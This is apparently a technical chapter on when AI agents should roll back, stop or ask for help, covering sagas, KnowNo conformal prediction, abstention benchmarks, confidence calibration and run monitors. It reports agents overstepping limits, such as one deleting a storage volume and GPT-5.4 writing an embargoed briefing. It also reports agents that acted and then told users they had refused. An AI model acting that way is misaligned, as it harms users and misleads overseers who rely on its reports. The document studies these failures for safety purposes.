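Restoring a workspace doesn't undo an agent's actions outside it. Yu and colleagues note that a rollback can't retract an email. AgentRewind also can't reverse a network request or a call to an outside service.

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle such cases in their 1987 paper "Sagas". They divided a long operation into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each transaction that may need undoing has a compensating transaction, *C*, that makes up for its effects. If the operation fails after *T*ⱼ, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

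*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensation doesn't restore the original state. The user in the flight example could cancel the unwanted ticket but would not get a full refund. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, have no compensation.

A rollback can also cause an agent to repeat an external action. Suppose an agent pays for an order at step 12, hits an error at step 15 and returns to step 10. Its context no longer contains a record of the payment, so it may pay again. A simple retry carries a similar risk if the payment went through but the reply got lost.

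Restoring a saved point can also repeat the effects of earlier actions. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the results of earlier steps from its log instead of running them again. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, RIR resets the simulator and replays the agent's earlier actions. This is harmless in a simulator, but with a real email account it would resend every earlier message. With either approach, the agent generates the steps after the restore point afresh, so it may repeat actions it had already taken there.

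Many payment services let a program attach a unique identifier to each request, and carry out only one request per identifier. After a rollback, this prevents a double payment only if the harness has kept the identifier outside the saved state and reuses it. If the model generates a new identifier, the service will treat the second request as a separate payment.

The agent also needs to know what it has already done. RIR's instructions say that the memory must never describe the present, because the rollback has undone the earlier state. This makes sense for files in the workspace, but a rollback cannot unsend an email. An agent with access to outside services would therefore need a separate record of the actions it has completed there. The harness should preserve this record through every rollback and present its contents as still true.

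## Stopping or asking for help when uncertain

Some actions can't be undone, so an agent should sometimes halt, meaning that it ends or pauses the run, or asks a person, instead of taking the next action. It needs to halt often enough to avoid doing damage, but not so often that its user is left with most of the work.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a calibrated rule for when a language model planning a robot's actions should ask for help. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.

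These scores may be badly wrong as probabilities, so a fixed cut-off such as 90% would have no clear meaning. KnowNo sets its cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that looks at how the scores behaved on earlier examples:

1. Collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example, calculate *κ* = 1 − *f*, where *f* is the score the model gave the correct option. A high *κ* means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
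3. Choose a tolerable failure rate, *ε*. Sort the *κ* values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. This value is *q*.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. If more than one remains, ask a person to choose.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose the 341st value is 0.9, so the cut-off is 0.1. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both pass and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.93, no other option can pass, and the robot goes ahead.

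The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its *κ* therefore has about an 85% chance of being among the lowest 341 of 401, and whenever it is, the correct option passes. Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off slightly so that they can reuse one set of examples and be 99% confident of reaching the target.

### What the guarantee covers

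The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are poor. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E but still reached the 85% target. It needed help in 86% of situations, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, a robot using PaLM 2 and KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked for help. The robot with KnowNo completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out.

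The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could be right in 95% of easy situations and 50% of hard ones and still meet a target of 85%. Meeting the target can also require a lot of help. When a robot arm sorted food over several steps with a target of 75%, it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

Conformal prediction assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the examples and is independent of them. A task with several steps breaks this assumption, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole task as one example, whose score is the lowest that any of its correct steps receives. If that score meets the threshold, every correct step does too, so the guarantee covers the full task.

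KnowNo's 85% guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. If an update changes what a command prints, or the agent moves to an unfamiliar server, the guarantee may no longer hold, and KnowNo cannot detect this. KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the model describes the surroundings accurately and that the person answers correctly. The first assumption fails when an agent works from a false summary of its own disk.

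### Giving agents permission to quit

Much of the later work on software agents offers no such guarantee and examines whether agents will stop at all. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios with simulated tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. Every request was well meant but left out something important. In one scenario, the user wants to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

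Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A longer instruction that listed the situations where they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows the effect of the longer instruction on six of the models.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Change in helpfulness | Runs the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
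| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness slightly understates the problem because it includes small gains by open models that rarely quit. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average. More importantly, every scenario contained a risk, so the experiment can't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a task it should have finished. Another limitation is that a language model simulated the tools and awarded both scores.

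*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem by presenting each of its 263 tasks in two versions. The agent should complete one version. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. So an agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair fully right.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back correctly in 59% of the others. They refused about equally often whether the task would change something (63%) or only produce a report (62%), so they weren't noticeably more careful when a task would make a lasting change.

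Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don’t Measure*, call this tendency to proceed "compliance bias" and attribute it to training and benchmarks that both reward agents for going ahead. Some newer tests reward asking instead. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five critical pieces of information in each task. The agent can recover each piece only by asking a simulated person about that specific gap.

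### Uncertainty across steps

KnowNo calculates a score for each choice. An agent with a long task also needs to estimate whether the run as a whole is still sound. The simplest estimate multiplies the agent's confidence in each of its *T* steps:

*R* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*_T

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. If an agent is 99% confident at each of 20 steps but right only 97% of the time, the product is 82% and the true chance of success is 54%. The product is too low when steps depend on the same belief. For example, if ten steps all depend on one belief that has a 90% chance of being true, and nothing else can fail, the run succeeds 90% of the time, but the product is 35%.

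According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), two systems from 2025, SAUP and UProp, were the first to model how uncertainty spreads through an agent's steps. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at critical steps. UProp separates the uncertainty in the current decision from the uncertainty carried over from earlier ones.

Evidence that confidence estimates work is mixed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence that four models stated during runs of up to 50 steps. This stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

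*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence score for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, measuring how often a successful run scored higher than a failed one. Random scores would give 50%. Scores based on the probabilities of the model's words fell below that in 91 of 240 tests. On three sets of customer-service tasks, the best of the paper's simplified versions of SAUP averaged 43%. Asking the model to judge its own transcript did better, at about 69%, as did comparing the run's actions with those of three repeat runs, at about 70%. Those last two figures use the best variant in each test, which a developer couldn't know in advance.

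Even the better scores are of limited use for deciding when an agent should stop. Bouchard and Chauhan calculated them after the run had ended, and an agent can't make a real payment three more times to check whether it would act the same way. They warn that using an untested score as a safety gate could give false assurance.

### When halting pays

Suppose an agent had a reliable estimate, *p*, of the chance that its next action is a mistake. Let *L* be the loss from that mistake and *S* the cost of stopping, including the delay and the person's time. Continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and halting costs *S*, so the agent should halt if

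*p* × *L* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S*/*L*

The table uses invented figures, apart from the $47 that the unwanted flight ticket would have cost after its refund.

| Next action | Loss if it is a mistake | Cost of halting | Halt if the chance of a mistake exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a set of tests | $1 | $5 | Never halt |
| Pay for all pending flights | $47 | $5 | 11% |
| Delete a storage volume | $50,000 | $5 | 0.01% |

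No single confidence threshold suits all three. Lin and colleagues trace the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which a classifier declines to answer if its probability of being right is below 1 − *λ*. Here *λ* is the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error, which equals *S*/*L*.

The rule assumes that halting prevents the whole loss. If the person who takes over makes the same mistake with probability *h*, halting reduces the expected loss by only (*p* − *h*) × *L*. An agent that is 5% likely to be wrong has little reason to consult a person who is 4% likely to be wrong. Asking also has to happen before the mistake becomes irreversible. An agent that may have misread a date can usefully ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket, but asking after the purchase can't prevent the loss, even though the agent is just as likely to be wrong.

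A quick check is often better than stopping or asking for help. In their longer instruction, Bonagiri and colleagues told agents not to quit if they could first learn more through safe actions.

### False alarms over a long run

In practice, a person or a program has to estimate *p* while the agent works. Zhao and colleagues tested this by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor. It read the opening part of a terminal run and judged whether the run had passed lock-in by that point. They used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

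When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 18.2% of the openings that were past lock-in when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. Since 82% of failed runs continued well beyond lock-in, a monitor like this could reduce wasted computing, but it would rarely prevent the failure. The restart experiments showed that the human labels for lock-in are uncertain, so some alarms counted as late may have come while recovery was still possible.

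The monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of early openings from successful runs. That seems low, but a harness would repeat the check throughout a run. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the share of sound runs that the harness stops over 30 checks is

1 − 0.975³⁰ ≈ 53%

Real checks aren't independent, because each rereads most of the same transcript. If the same few runs triggered every false alarm, the harness would stop only 2.5% of sound runs. Without knowing where the actual share falls between that figure and the one for independent checks, a developer who wants to stop at most 5% of sound runs would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per check.

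*E-valuator* (2025) describes a method that instead accumulates evidence over the whole run. After each step, it calculates how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the tolerated share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. If *α* is 0.05, the threshold is 20. The ratio averages 1 across successful runs at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 in a successful run is at most 1 in 20. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, this limit holds however long the run lasts.

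For example, suppose a check gives a warning 2.5% of the time in sound runs and 15% of the time in failing ones. Each warning multiplies the ratio by 6, and each quiet check multiplies it by about 0.87. Two warnings are then needed to reach 20, and they are enough if there have been no more than four quiet checks. As a result, the alarm comes later, or not at all, in some failing runs. A developer also has to estimate both sets of probabilities from past runs, so the limit becomes unreliable if the agent's work changes, as with KnowNo.

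### Confident agents with false beliefs

The main objection to halting on uncertainty is that an agent may be confident in a false belief, as the website-building agent seems to have been. KnowNo would probably have kept only one option and let that agent continue.

Zhao and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When their monitor had the task's name, it caught only 15% of the failures caused by false premises, compared with 38% of those caused by the environment. When it had the task's requirements, it caught 32% of the false-premise failures. Comparison with the task revealed more about these failures than the agent's behaviour did.

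Agents often fail to stop even after seeing a reason to. In some *AgentAbstain* tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the reason in a tool's output and proceeded anyway. We don't know how confident these agents were. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then wrote the briefing that the label prohibited.

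Resampling the agent's next action several times is also unlikely to help. When Bouchard and Chauhan did this with the transcript fixed, the resulting score ranked successful airline runs above failed ones at most 59% of the time. A false belief in the transcript would influence every sample in the same way.

Despite this objection, confidence does contain some information, because models asked to judge a finished transcript do better than chance in most of Bouchard and Chauhan's tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of an agent's risky actions are mistakes, and that it reports low confidence before 40% of its mistakes and 5% of its correct actions. When the agent reports low confidence, the chance of a mistake is 77%, which is a good reason to stop. When it reports high confidence, the chance is still 21%, which is too high for it to go ahead and pay for the flights in the table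 above.

### Other reasons to halt

A harness can use other triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence:

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss or wrongly stop |
|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions | A confident agent whose picture of the world is wrong | Errors that produce the expected output |
| No progress | Loops and repeated failures | Steady work in the wrong place; slow but sound work |
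| Cap on repair steps | Long repairs of the wrong problem | Errors the agent hasn't noticed; difficult repairs that would succeed |
| Irreversible action | Severe damage, whatever the agent believes | Harm from many small actions; safe deletions |

Watching for failed predictions is the most direct remedy for an agent's confident false belief, as it is for a kidnapped robot's. A harness could halt the agent after several failed predictions in a row, or first ask it to recheck its assumptions.

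The value of a stall rule depends on how it measures progress. The website-building agent produced a new page at almost every step, so a rule that counted new files would have given it a high score. A rule that flags repeated commands would catch an agent that keeps searching the same site, but it could also stop one that is properly waiting for a server to start. A better rule would flag repetition without new information, such as the same command, the same files and the same output, though it would still need an exception for waiting.

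Zhao and colleagues recommend capping the number of repair steps, since successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. However, a cap of 5 steps would interrupt up to half of the recoveries that would have succeeded. It is therefore safer if reaching the cap triggers a new diagnosis, and the harness halts only if that also fails.

*Knowing When to Quit*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, offers a more flexible rule for mathematical reasoning. A small program reads the model's internal state at each step, estimates the chance of a correct answer, and stops the attempt if that chance falls below a chosen level. On the hardest problems, this nearly doubled the accuracy of the answers the model did give. Unlike an abandoned calculation, however, an abandoned change to a server can leave effects behind.

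The halting rule is a reason to ignore the agent's confidence when an action is irreversible. With a threshold of 0.01%, an agent could delete a volume without asking only if its error rate was below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% sure of that from experience alone, a developer would need about 30,000 deletions without a mistake. Requiring a person's approval for every such deletion is much easier, and it would have interrupted the PocketOS agent no matter how confident it was. The harness or the hosting service should enforce this requirement, since the models in *AgentAbstain* were hardly more cautious when an action would change something.

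If the agent asks for approval fifty times a day and the answer is nearly always yes, the person will probably stop reading the requests. Requiring approval for only a few kinds of action helps, and so does showing the person the facts needed to decide, such as which environment uses the volume.

### When halting does harm

The loss from stopping, *S*, depends on where in the task the agent stops. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new database. It plans to close the shop, copy the orders, point the website to the new database and reopen. After copying, it finds that the two databases contain different numbers of orders.

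Say there is a 10% chance that continuing would lose orders worth $5,000, for an expected loss of $500. If the agent had found the problem before closing the shop, halting would have cost a few dollars of someone's time and been the obvious choice. But the shop is now closed and losing $500 an hour, and nobody can look at it for two hours. Halting would therefore cost $1,000, so the rule favours continuing over halting immediately. A better option than either is for the agent to point the website back to the old database, reopen the shop and then halt.

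An agent can only do this if it has kept the old database and hasn't yet taken new orders in the new one. A plan for such work should therefore include a way to reach a safe stopping point from each stage, and the agent should raise its doubts before the first stage that is hard to interrupt safely. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven models pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling the flight. Stopping at that point is correct under most rules, even though it leaves the traveller without a seat.

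Halting the agent also doesn't stop the processes it has started. In the Mythic Society incident, the deletion continued until the user shut down the Linux environment. A harness that ends a run may need to stop the run's background processes, or leave some running if stopping them would do more damage.

A person can't take over a task without being told that the agent has stopped. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs in which the agent should have held back, it did not take the critical action but never said that it was refusing or needed an answer. In another 2.6%, it acted and then told the user that it had refused. A user who believed that message might repeat the task by hand and, for example, send the same payment twice. The harness can prevent this by attaching its own record of completed actions to the agent's message.
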